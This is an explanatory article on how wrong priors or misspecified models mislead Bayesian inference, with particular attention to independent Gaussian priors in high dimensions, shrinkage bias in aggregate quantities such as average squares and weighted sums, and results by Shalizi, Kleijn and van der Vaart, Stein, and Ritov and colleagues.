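# How a wrong prior or a wrong model misleads Bayesian inference, with a focus on Gaussian priors in high dimensions

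## What a posterior assumes, and what a Gaussian prior claims in many dimensions

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data by updating probabilities. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before the data are seen, and with a model of how those quantities give rise to data. For any setting of the unknowns, the model assigns a probability to the data that were in fact observed. That probability, taken as a function of the unknowns, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after the data. For unknowns θ and data y,

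p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ.

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability, but the posterior it gives is only as good as the prior and likelihood. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that reading the posterior literally requires a prior that encodes exactly what the analyst believed beforehand and a likelihood that matches exactly how the data arose, or at least how the analyst thinks they arose. Jewson judges that analysts almost never meet these conditions in practice. A full prior contains infinitely many probability statements, and an analyst has time to think through only a few. With a wrong prior or likelihood, the rule still returns a posterior, often a narrow one, and the calculation looks the same as it would with correct inputs.

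### The Gaussian update

The simplest case has one unknown number μ and one measurement Y of it. Let Y follow N(μ, σ²), the Gaussian (or normal) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let the prior for μ be N(0, τ²). The logarithm of prior times likelihood is then, up to a constant,

−(Y − μ)²/(2σ²) − μ²/(2τ²).

This is a quadratic in μ, so the posterior is Gaussian too. Completing the square gives

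posterior mean = τ²Y/(τ² + σ²), posterior variance = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²), called the shrinkage factor, multiplies the measurement and pulls the estimate towards zero. With τ = σ = 1 and a measurement of 3, the posterior mean is 1.5 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. With m independent measurements, the same formulas hold if we replace Y with the average of the measurements and σ² with σ²/m.

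The posterior variance does not depend on Y, so the stated uncertainty stays the same even when the data flatly contradict the prior. Under the same prior, a measurement of 30 is about twenty standard deviations from what the analyst expected, yet the posterior has mean 15 and the same standard deviation of 0.71.

*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a case that shows how much an estimate can depend on τ. A researcher had used a survey of about 3,000 people to argue that beautiful parents have more daughters. The share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3. Under a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, the true difference has a 99.2% probability of being positive. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable,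 and known differences between groups of parents are about half a point or less. A Gaussian prior with τ = 0.5 points gives a shrinkage factor of 0.25/(0.25 + 10.89), or 0.022, and an estimate of about 0.2 points. With τ = 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.007 points. The data are so weak that the prior determines the conclusion in every version of the analysis, and the flat prior misleads because it gives most of its weight to differences that no demographer would believe.

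### When more data corrects a wrong prior

A model is misspecified if no value of its unknowns gives the process that produced the data. A prior is misspecified if it gives little or no probability to the region or pattern where the truth lies, which can happen even when the model is right. Some authors use "misspecified prior" only for extreme cases. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) uses it for priors under which the posterior will in general never converge to the truth, for example because they exclude everything close to it.

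The usual measure of either error is coverage. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability. Its coverage is how often such an interval contains the true value when that value stays fixed and the data are drawn repeatedly. Bayes' rule does not guarantee 95% coverage for each fixed true value. For example, suppose that τ = σ = 1 in the Gaussian update and that μ is really 5, five prior standard deviations from zero. The posterior then behaves as follows.

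| Measurements | Average posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 4.995 | 0.03 | 94.7% |

The interval almost always misses the true value after a single measurement, but after a thousand the bad prior does almost no harm. This is because the logarithm of the posterior contains one term for the prior and one for each observation, so the data's contribution grows with the number of observations while the prior's stays fixed.

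The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this general. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 24* state it for a fixed number of unknowns, a correct model, some smoothness, and a prior whose density is continuous and positive around the truth. Under those conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. The Gaussian's variance is the inverse of the Fisher information (the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak), divided by the number of observations n. The posterior converges to this Gaussian in total variation distance, which means that the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event goes to zero. The limit does not depend on the prior, so analysts who start with different priors that meet these conditions approach the same posterior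 as n grows.

The theorem also implies that, in the limit, the posterior's variance equals the variance of its centre from one data set to the next (Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). Posterior intervals are then wide enough to reflect the estimate's real error, so a 95% interval contains the truth about 95% of the time.

The posterior can concentrate near the truth only if the prior puts positive probability there. If the prior for μ had put no probability above 4, no amount of data could have moved the posterior to 5. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior then concentrates around whatever is closest to the truth among the possibilities the prior allows. The same measure of closeness applies when the model is wrong.

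### What the posterior converges to when the model is wrong

More data wears down a prior's influence, but, as Jewson points out, it generally does nothing to cure a wrong model. Suppose the data come from a distribution with density g, and no θ gives g. Divide the log-likelihood by n. By the law of large numbers the result approaches the average of log p(X | θ) when X follows g, and this average equals a constant minus

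D(g ‖ p_θ) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x)/p(x | θ)] dx.

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the model's density. It is zero only when the two agree. The pseudo-true value θ* is the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth in this divergence. If another value of θ has a divergence larger by δ, its likelihood relative to that of θ* shrinks roughly as e^(−nδ) as n grows, so the posterior concentrates at θ*.

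There may be more than one such value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a set that can contain several points, and that it need not converge within that set. In a two-hypothesis example by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the posterior swings erratically between two equally wrong answers forever. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to one point. Exponential models, which include the Gaussian, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

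Settling on one point still leaves the question of width. Write s(x) for the derivative of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ, evaluated at θ*. Let V be minus the average second derivative there, and let J be the variance of s(X), with both averages taken under the true distribution g. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ then satisfies, to a good approximation for large n,

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (1/n) Σ V⁻¹ s(Xᵢ).

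From one data set to the next, θ̂ therefore varies around θ* with variance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, called the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior is nonetheless close to a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with variance V⁻¹/n. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances are equal, as in the ordinary theorem. The variances generally differ when the model is wrong, so the posterior interval has the wrong width even though it is centred correctly.

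For a single unknown, the size of the failure depends only on the ratio J/V. A 95% interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and the estimate's actual standard deviation is √(J/V) times the posterior's. The coverage is therefore the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within 1.96/√(J/V) of zero. The sample size cancels, so collecting more data shortens the interval without changing its coverage.

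Bochkina adds that the sandwich variance is the smallest that an unbiased estimator of θ* can have when the true model is unknown. A narrower posterior therefore implies more precision than any unbiased estimator can achieve. No interval can show whether θ* is the quantity the analyst wanted to know. Sometimes it is by construction, as with a mean, but in other problems the parameter of the closest wrong model is of no particular interest.

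### A Gaussian that is too narrow

*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (Shalizi, 2009) gives a small example that can be worked out by hand. Each data point is drawn from N(−1, 1) or N(1, 1) with equal probability. The resulting distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, of which 1 comes from the variance within each component and 1 from the distance between their means. The analyst, unaware of the mixture, uses the model N(μ, 1) and a Gaussian prior for μ centred on zero.

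With τ = 1, the posterior after n observations is Gaussian with mean nX̄/(n + 1), where X̄ is the sample average, and variance 1/(n + 1). Both go to zero as n grows, so the analyst becomes certain that the data follow N(0, 1), even though the sample variance converges to 2. Under the fitted distribution, 4.6% of observations should lie more than two units from zero, but 16% actually do.

The pseudo-true value is the true mean, because the average log-likelihood of a value μ is −(2 + μ²)/2 plus a constant, which is largest at μ = 0. But the 95% credible interval is too short. Here V = 1 and J = 2, so the interval has half-width 1.96/√n, while the sample average has standard deviation √2/√n. The interval therefore extends only 1.96/1.414 = 1.39 of these standard deviations to each side, and it covers the true mean about 83% of the time, whether n is 100 or 1,000,000.

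A variance of 2 is a mild departure from the assumed 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) consider the same model with data of any variance σ² and observe that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. At σ² = 100, the nominal 95% interval covers 15.5% of the time. At σ² = 1/4, it covers 99.99% of the time, so it is wider than necessary, but this is rarely dangerous.

The day after publishing the example, Shalizi added that he was not accusing working Bayesians of being this foolish. A sensible practitioner would run a posterior predictive check, simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. With 100 observations, the fitted model predicts a sample variance of 1, give or take 0.14, while the observed variance will be near 2, so the check would clearly expose the problem. Shalizi's point is that this check is not part of formal Bayesian inference. Bayes'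 rule only redistributes probability among the values of μ that the analyst included, so it cannot increase the variance that the model assumes.

After the failed check, the analyst would probably treat the variance as unknown too. The model is still wrong, since a mixture of two Gaussians is not Gaussian, but V and J for the mean now agree and its interval covers 95% of the time. The interval for the variance, however, is too wide. Under the model, the sample variance has variance 8/n, but the true figure is 6/n, so the nominal 95% interval covers about 98% of the time. A wrong model can therefore give sound intervals for one quantity and unsound ones for another. This also limits the common remedy of a learning rate, a single exponent on the likelihood that makes all the data count for less.

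### Ten thousand unknowns

Shalizi's analyst has one unknown and unlimited observations, so the prior's influence vanishes and any error comes from the model alone. With many unknowns, the prior can itself mislead the analyst, and the standard choice of an independent Gaussian for each unknown is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

Let θ₁, …, θ_d be independent with distribution N(0, τ²). Each prior on its own is a modest assumption that θᵢ is probably within 2τ of zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each square θᵢ² has mean τ² and variance 2τ⁴, because the fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3τ⁴. The squares are independent, so their means and variances add, and the sum θ₁² + … + θ_d² has mean dτ² and standard deviation √(2d) τ². For d = 10,000 and τ = 1, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 141.

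| Unknowns | Range holding 95% of the prior for the average square (τ = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 to 5.02 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.972 to 1.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.997 to 1.003 |

An analyst who chose N(0, 1) as a vague default has thus made a precise claim about the average square, probably without noticing. Suppose the true average square is 0.5. Individual unknowns would typically be around ±0.7, which is unremarkable under a standard Gaussian. But with 10,000 unknowns, a standard tail bound for the sum of squares puts the prior probability of an average square that low below 10⁻⁴¹⁹. The prior also tightly constrains other averages. The plain average of the θᵢ has prior standard deviation 0.01, and the number of unknowns larger than 2 in size is 455, give or take 21, though the prior leaves open which ones they are.

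Most of the prior's probability lies in a thin shell, even though the density is highest at the origin. When d = 10,000, the length of the vector (θ₁, …, θ_d) is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The volume available at distance r grows like r^(d−1) and the density falls like e^(−r²/2), so their product peaks sharply near r = √d.

Gelman and colleagues use this concentration to warn against choosing priors one parameter at a time. They write that an analyst whose knowledge places the coefficients near such a sphere has a genuine prior; otherwise it is "just a probability measure in the wrong place at the wrong time". Their text gives the sphere a radius of 1, but Simpson agreed when a reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that it should be √d. More fundamentally, the reader also objected that concentration is not unique to the Gaussian, since even points spread uniformly through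 a solid ball in many dimensions lie almost all near its surface. Simpson replied that he was concerned with the effect on the posterior, which will stay near the prior's shell unless there is an extremely large amount of data, and that some other priors do not have this problem. He named the horseshoe and the spike and slab, both designed for cases where most unknowns are near zero and a few are large.

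The geometry in the objection is correct, but it does not justify the default choice. The choice of prior should depend on whether the analyst meant to fix the radius. Giving τ its own prior leaves the average square about as uncertain as τ², however many unknowns there are. Fixing τ at a convenient value removes that uncertainty.

Small disagreements about τ grow accordingly. For two priors with standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second from the first is

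d × [log(τ₂/τ₁) + τ₁²/(2τ₂²) − 1/2].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the priors N(0, τ₁²I) and N(0, τ₂²I) is proportional to the number of unknowns d, because independent unknowns contribute equal amounts. Let τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 1.05. For one unknown the divergence is 0.0023 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which is far too small to tell the two priors apart from a single draw. For 10,000 unknowns it is 23 nats, so a typical draw from the first prior has a density under it about ten billion times its density under the second. The two priors concentrate on shells with radii of 100 and 105, each less than one unit thick. Their total variation distance exceeds 0.999, which means that some event has probability near one under one prior and near zero under the other. A difference in τ that hardly matters for any one coefficient can therefore make two priors disagree almost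 completely about the whole vector.

### Data per unknown

Whether such a contradiction affects the conclusions depends on the data. *Large ball probability, Gaussian comparison and anti-concentration* (2017) addresses this question for linear models by changing the covariance of a Gaussian prior and measuring the divergence between the old posterior and the new one. In the Gaussian case, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose there are a million measurements, each of a single unknown with σ = 1, divided equally among d unknowns whose true values have an average square of 1.

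| Unknowns | Measurements of each | Weight on the prior mean (τ = 1) | Divergence between the posteriors for τ = 1 and τ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000000004 nats |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.4 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 1,700 nats |

Every row has the same total amount of data, but the weight on the prior mean is negligible in the first row and one half in the last. With m measurements of each of the d unknowns, that weight is σ²/(mτ² + σ²), which does not depend on d or on the total number of measurements, md, once m is fixed.

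The requirement is stricter for statements about all the unknowns together. In the middle row, replacing the Gaussian prior with a flat one moves each estimate by about 0.01, a tenth of its posterior standard deviation, which is negligible for any single unknown. But the 10,000 small moves add up to a shift of length 1 in a posterior whose standard deviation in any direction is 0.1, so the two joint posteriors hardly overlap. In this set-up they merge only when m is large compared with d, so the total number of measurements must be large compared with d².

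*Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains why the theorem becomes harder to prove as the number of unknowns grows. The proof needs a region large enough to hold nearly all of the posterior but small enough for the prior to be roughly constant across it, and each added dimension makes it harder to meet both requirements. For general models, according to *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023), earlier work required at least that d³/n go to zero, where d is the number of unknowns and n is the sample size. With 10,000 unknowns, d³ is a trillion. These conditions were used to prove the theorem, and the prior's influence may fade with less data in a given problem, but they call for far more data than an applied analyst has in mind when trusting a large sample to outweigh the prior.

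In much modern work, the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of observations, and the prior continues to affect the posterior however large the dataset becomes. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes this regime for linear regression, where the posterior does not concentrate around the true coefficients as the number of observations grows. When the prior is the distribution that generated the coefficients, the posterior's mass lies in a thin band at a fixed distance from them. The survey conjectures similar behavior for wrong priors.

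Sáenz and Sur (2026), in *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out*, proved a version of this for wrong priors. Their result covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with smooth priors whose log density is strongly concave, and it assumes that a certain system of equations has a unique solution. They let the ratio of coefficients to observations tend to a constant. The average squared distance between a posterior draw and the truth then converges to a constant as well, typically a positive one. For any single coefficient βⱼ the posterior density approaches

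prior(b) × exp[−(b − mⱼ)²/(2v)], up to rescaling, where mⱼ = αβⱼ + sZⱼ

and Zⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. Apart from the factor α, this has the form of the update from a single noisy measurement. However large the data set, each coefficient gets the equivalent of one reading with fixed noise, and the prior keeps a fixed share in the answer.

This result depends on how the problem is scaled. Sáenz and Sur give the explanatory variables a variance of 1/n, which keeps the combined signal in each observation bounded as coefficients are added, so each coefficient contributes a shrinking share. If the signal from each coefficient did not shrink as more were added, the data could be enough to estimate the coefficients precisely. "Data per unknown" is therefore shorthand for information per unknown, relative to the width of the prior.

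A prior that still influences the posterior after the data are included can improve the estimate. In logistic regression, Sáenz and Sur found that the posterior mean under a standard Gaussian prior had a smaller mean squared error than the maximum likelihood estimate at every ratio of coefficients to observations they considered. When there is little data about each unknown, some shrinkage is better than none, but the same lack of data means that an error in the prior remains in the estimate.

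Gelman and colleagues doubt that larger data sets will make the problem go away, because analysts with large samples and rich data can and should ask finer questions. Those questions add more unknowns, each with little data to inform it.

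## Estimating one total from ten thousand noisy measurements

A wrong prior can bias a summary of ten thousand unknowns, even though the summary draws on ten thousand measurements. For example, a researcher might want to know how much a treatment's effect varies across 10,000 hospitals, without needing to know the effect at any one of them. Each hospital's measurement may be so noisy that the prior dominates the estimate of its effect. Combining the hospitals averages out most of the noise, but it does not remove the prior's errors if they are all in the same direction.

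Let μ₁, …, μ_k be k = 10,000 unknowns, and let each measurement Yᵢ follow N(μᵢ, 1). We want to estimate the average square, θ = (μ₁² + … + μ_k²)/k. Suppose the true θ is 0.1, so a typical unknown is about a third the size of the noise. The table gives three estimates for a typical data set, in which the average of the Yᵢ² is 1.1.

| Method | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior under an N(0, 1) prior for each unknown | 0.775 | 0.010 |
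| Posterior under a flat prior for each unknown | 2.100 | 0.025 |
| Average of the Yᵢ², minus 1 | 0.100 | 0.0155 |

In both posteriors, the true value is more than 60 standard deviations from the mean, while a one-line formula that uses no prior estimates it accurately.

### Where the three answers come from

Each measurement is Yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. Its square, Yᵢ² = μᵢ² + 2μᵢεᵢ + εᵢ², has mean μᵢ² + 1, so subtracting 1 from the average of the Yᵢ² gives an unbiased estimate of θ, meaning that its average over repeated data sets is the true value. The variance of Yᵢ² is 4μᵢ² + 2, which averages 2.4 across the unknowns, so the estimate has standard deviation √2.4/100 = 0.0155.

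Under the N(0, 1) prior, the posterior for μᵢ is N(Yᵢ/2, 1/2). The mean of a variable's square is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the posterior mean of μᵢ² is Yᵢ²/4 + 1/2. The average of Yᵢ² is 1.1, so the posterior mean of the average μᵢ² is 1.1/4 + 1/2 = 0.775. The square of an N(m, v) variable has variance 2v² + 4m²v, which averages 1.05 here, so the posterior standard deviation of the average μᵢ² over ten thousand measurements is √1.05/100 ≈ 0.010.

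Under the flat prior, the posterior for μᵢ is N(Yᵢ, 1), and the posterior mean of μᵢ² is Yᵢ² + 1. But Yᵢ² already exceeds μᵢ² by 1 on average because of the noise. The posterior mean adds the noise variance again when it should subtract it, so the estimate of the average square is 2.1. The flat prior puts much more weight on large average squares, even though it seems neutral about each unknown, because nearly all the volume in 10,000 dimensions lies far from the origin.

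The flat-prior failure comes from Stein's *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals* (1959). Stein was criticizing fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's method for obtaining a distribution for an unknown without a prior, which in this problem gives the same answer as a flat prior. Plante pointed out in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example* (1984) that, for large samples, the same set of values can belong to two standard families of confidence sets, one with coverage close to 0 and the other close to 1. Low coverage therefore counts against the rule that produces the intervals, but it does not settle how much to trust a single interval.

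### Why the errors do not cancel

For a fixed μᵢ, the posterior mean of μᵢ² under the N(0, 1) prior is on average (μᵢ² + 1)/4 + 1/2. This exceeds μᵢ² by 0.75(1 − μᵢ²), or 0.675 on average across the hospitals. The posterior standard deviation of a single μᵢ² is about 1.02, which is larger than this average error, so an analyst looking at one hospital would see nothing wrong. Averaging over many hospitals shrinks the standard deviation, but the average error stays at about 0.675.

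| Unknowns averaged | Posterior standard deviation | Bias | Bias in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.675 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.675 | 66 |

The posterior is so narrow because it treats the errors as independent and centred on zero, which would be right if the prior were correct. Unknowns drawn from N(0, 1) have squares that average 1, so 0.75(1 − μᵢ²) would be positive for some and negative for others, and would average about 0.

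For a general prior variance τ², noise variance σ² and shrinkage factor s, the posterior mean of θ is

(1 − s²) τ² + s² (average of the Yᵢ² − σ²).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean of θ and the unbiased estimate. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* that when the signal is weak, the prior mean gets almost all the weight. Suppose the analyst chooses τ² = 0.05, half the true average square. Then s² is 0.002, and the posterior for θ is 0.0501 ± 0.0007. The ten thousand measurements barely move the estimate from the prior mean, even though they are enough to estimate θ to within about 15%.

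Comparing the data with the prior's predictions gives an analyst some protection, but a small discrepancy can accompany a very large error in the posterior. Under the N(0, 1) prior, the average of the Yᵢ² should be 2, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the observed value of 1.10 rules that out. With τ² = 0.05, the predicted average is 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The observed value is then only 3.4 standard deviations from the prediction, yet the posterior for θ is centered 70 of its own standard deviations from the truth.

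### Learning the prior variance from the data

The natural repair is to estimate τ² from the data instead of fixing it. Averaged over the prior for μᵢ, each Yᵢ follows N(0, 1 + τ²), so all 10,000 measurements can be used to estimate τ². If τ² has a smooth prior of its own, its posterior is about 0.100 ± 0.0156. The posterior for θ is then 0.100 ± 0.0155, which matches the unbiased estimate in both centre and width.

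The width depends on including the uncertainty about τ² in the calculation. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, and the simplest version treats the estimate of τ² as exact. The stated standard deviation of θ is then 0.0014, about a tenth of the real one, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value 14% of the time. A hierarchical prior, which gives τ² its own distribution, avoids this. *Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods* (2023) describes a version by the statistician Bradley Efron with a flat prior on τ² + 1.

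The repair works because the question and the hyperparameter coincide. A single learned variance describes the average square of all the unknowns, and θ is that average. Suppose instead that μᵢ² is 0.2 for the first 5,000 hospitals and 0 for the rest, and that the analyst wants the average square for the first group. The overall average is still 0.1, so the model still learns τ² ≈ 0.1 and s ≈ 1/11. The first group's Yᵢ² average 1.2, and the posterior mean of its average square is

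1.2/121 + 1/11 = 0.101,

with a standard deviation of 0.016. The truth, 0.2, is six standard deviations away. The posterior for the second group is 0.099, although every unknown in it is zero. The unbiased estimate for the first group, using only its own measurements, is 0.20 ± 0.024.

A separate variance for each group would fix this, but only if the analyst thought of the grouping. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 10,000 hospitals in half, so nobody can check them all. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, traces the problem to exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the unknowns carries no information. An analyst who knows of nothing that distinguishes the hospitals will naturally assume it. But it implies that any two large groups, chosen without looking at the values, have nearly equal averages, which few analysts would knowingly assume.

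Learning τ² also leaves the Gaussian shape in place. Ritov and colleagues simulated draws from a Gaussian prior with a random τ and measured how often the average fourth power of the unknowns, measured from their mean, was below 2.5 times the squared variance. For a Gaussian, it is 3 times. The probability was 0.82 with 5 unknowns, 0.27 with 50, 0.0025 with 500 and negligible with 5,000. With many unknowns, a modest departure from the Gaussian shape is therefore nearly impossible under the prior, whatever the value of τ.

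Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that works for estimating a weighted sum of squares, with weight gᵢ on μᵢ². They give μᵢ the variance τ²/gᵢ − σ² and learn τ² from the data. The estimate of τ² is then the average of gᵢYᵢ², the statistic needed to estimate the weighted sum. But under this prior, a hospital's effect is likely to be smaller just because the analyst gives that hospital more weight. They conjecture that grouping units with similar weights and learning a variance for each group would avoid this odd prior, though it would require many more hyperparameters. Neither prior works well when most μᵢ are zero and a few are large.

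### A weighted sum of pixels

The same difficulty arises for weighted sums without squares. A posterior mean is an expectation, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the posterior mean of Σgᵢβᵢ is ΣgᵢE[βᵢ | data]. Ritov and colleagues call this the plug-in property. Because of it, an analyst using one prior cannot shrink the individual estimates for accuracy and leave them unshrunk when adding them up.

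They demonstrated the consequences with two pictures, chosen at random from the small collection supplied with Matlab. The unknowns βᵢ were the 110,100 grey levels of a 367 × 300 picture of a simulated fluid jet, and each measurement Xᵢ was βᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance 169. The prior gave every pixel an independent Gaussian distribution whose mean m was very close to the true mean of the grey levels and whose variance, 315.786, was their true variance, so it was more accurate than any real analyst's prior would be.

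The shrinkage factor is 315.786/484.786 = 0.651, so the posterior mean for a pixel is m + 0.651(Xᵢ − m). Its mean squared error, averaged over the picture, is 0.651 × 169 = 110. The paper says the Bayesian error is "approximately 65% smaller" than that of the raw measurements, but by this formula it is about 65% of the raw error, or 35% smaller.

The weights gᵢ came from the second picture, an image of a lumbar spine. Over 1,000 simulations, the root mean squared error was 1.04 for the weighted sum of the raw measurements and 19.01 for the weighted sum of the improved pixels. Nearly all of the latter error was bias.

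The posterior does not reveal this error. The raw sum has standard deviation 13‖g‖ = 1.04, where 13 is the noise standard deviation and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so ‖g‖ = 0.08. The posterior treats the pixels as independent, each with variance 110, so the weighted sum has posterior standard deviation 0.08 × √110 = 0.84. The actual error is about 23 times as large.

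The bias is −0.349 Σgᵢ(βᵢ − m). If the pixels were independent draws from the prior, this would typically be about 0.5. To reach 19, the two pictures need a correlation of only about 0.12 or a little more, which is weak but far above the 0.003 or so that independent pixels would give. The error in this weighted sum accounts for only about half a percent of the total squared error over all pixels, so accuracy across the picture doesn't guarantee accuracy in a particular sum.

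Two unrelated pictures can be correlated by accident. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), quoted by Ritov and colleagues, thought this very unlikely in a related sampling problem if the two sets of values had been chosen independently. But independence makes the correlation zero on average, not necessarily small in any one case. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a picture contains far fewer independent pieces than pixels. If two pictures were divided into the same 100 patches, with one random grey level per patch, their correlation would typically be about 0.1 in size, positive or negative, however many pixels each patch contained. In the extreme case of two independent random walks, where each value is the last one plus a random step, the correlation is spread over most of the range from −1 to 1, even for very long walks.

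In a second experiment, the quantity to estimate was simply the sum of the grey levels, but the number of measurements of each pixel was proportional to the spine image's brightness there. The prior shrinks the estimates more for pixels with fewer measurements, so the spine image again determined how the biases added up. Over 500 simulations, the error was 0.05 with the prior and 0.009 without it. When every pixel had the same number of measurements, the error was 0.0071 with the prior and 0.0072 without it.

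These experiments use one pair of pictures and a prior that no specialist in image restoration would choose. A prior that assumed neighbouring pixels were similar would shrink broad patterns less and would probably remove much of the bias. The analyst can build that prior because the picture shows which pixels are neighbours. The problem is harder when the analyst doesn't know how the unknowns are related, for example when hospitals share suppliers or referral networks that the analyst can't see.

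### Why no single prior works for every weighted sum

Ritov and colleagues prove that changing the prior cannot remove the problem for all weighted sums at once. They consider an infinite list of unknowns β₁, β₂, …, each measured as Xᵢ with noise variance 1/n, and assume that |βᵢ| ≤ i^(−α) for some α above 1/2. For any weights gᵢ whose squares add up to 1, the raw sum ΣgᵢXᵢ has standard deviation 1/√n. But for every prior confined to lists that satisfy the bound, there are unknowns that also satisfy it, and weights, for which the error of the posterior mean grows without bound relative to 1/√n as n increases.

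The proof starts with a single unknown β, known to lie between −a and a and measured with noise variance σ². As the true β increases, the average posterior mean increases at a rate equal to the average posterior variance divided by σ². The posterior variance cannot exceed a², so the rate is at most a²/σ². If a is half of σ, moving the true β from −a to a moves the average estimate by at most a quarter of that distance, or 0.5a. The biases at the two ends then differ by at least 1.5a, so at one end or the other the bias is at least 0.75a in absolute value.

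Now take α = 1 and n = 10,000, so that the noise has standard deviation 0.01. Beyond the 200th unknown, the bound 1/i is less than half of this. For a prior that treats the unknowns as independent, we can place each of these βᵢ at whichever end of its range gives a bias of at least 0.75/i. We then choose weights proportional to 1/i, with signs that make every bias count in the same direction. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 makes them about 14.2/i, and the total bias is at least

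0.75 × 14.2 × (1/201² + 1/202² + …) ≈ 0.053.

This is more than five times the raw sum's standard deviation of 0.01. With n = 100,000,000 the ratio is more than 50, and in general it grows like n^(1/(4α)). The theorem also covers priors under which the unknowns are dependent.

The construction works even with ordinary unknowns. According to Ritov and colleagues, if the βᵢ are drawn uniformly within their bounds, then for any given prior and almost every draw, there are weights that make the estimate fail. The failure depends on the weights matching the unknowns. If the signs of the weights in the example were random, the total bias would typically be about 0.002, well below the noise. The theorem is therefore a serious concern when the weights and the unknowns may share a pattern, but much less so when the weights are assigned at random.

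The failure also depends on the prior staying within the set. A flat prior on every βᵢ does not meet this condition, and its posterior gives the raw estimate and the correct width for every weighted sum. But the same flat prior led to an estimate of 2.1 for the average square when the truth was 0.1.

Ritov extends the argument to nonlinear summaries, such as the integral of the square of an unknown density. Even when the density is quite rough, a histogram estimate with a correction for noise has an error of order 1/√n. Ritov proves that, over a family of such integrals, Bayesian estimates must converge more slowly if the prior is chosen without regard to which integral the analyst wants.

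### Tailored priors and the meaning of bias

A Bayesian has two replies. The first is that they can always choose a prior to suit the question. For a weighted sum, Ritov and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that the sum becomes a single unknown, give it a flat prior and keep an ordinary prior for everything else. In the picture example, this would reduce the error for that sum to 1.04 and leave the restored picture almost unchanged, since it affects only one direction out of 110,100. They also prove that, under general conditions, for a stated combination of goals there is a prior that performs nearly as well in the worst case as any method.

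This is good advice for an applied analyst, because a flat prior on a sum that matters does very little harm. But the prior no longer describes what the analyst believes about the unknowns, since two people with the same beliefs but different questions would use different priors. Ritov distinguishes "subjective" Bayesians, whose priors express beliefs, from "formal" ones, who use whatever prior performs well, and argues that only formal Bayesians can use tailored priors. In practice, the posterior is reliable only for the questions the analyst had in mind, and someone who later uses it to compute another sum gets no warning that the result may be unreliable.

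The second reply is that bias at a fixed true value is the wrong standard. Every posterior mean is biased in this sense, and Ritov gives a short proof. If a posterior mean were unbiased for every true value, it would equal the true value plus error, so it would vary more than the true value does across draws from the prior. But the true value also equals the posterior mean plus the uncertainty that remains after the data, so the posterior mean must vary less. Both can hold only if the data determine the true value exactly. The biases cancel when averaged over the prior, so an analyst who believes the prior has no reason to expect them to accumulate.

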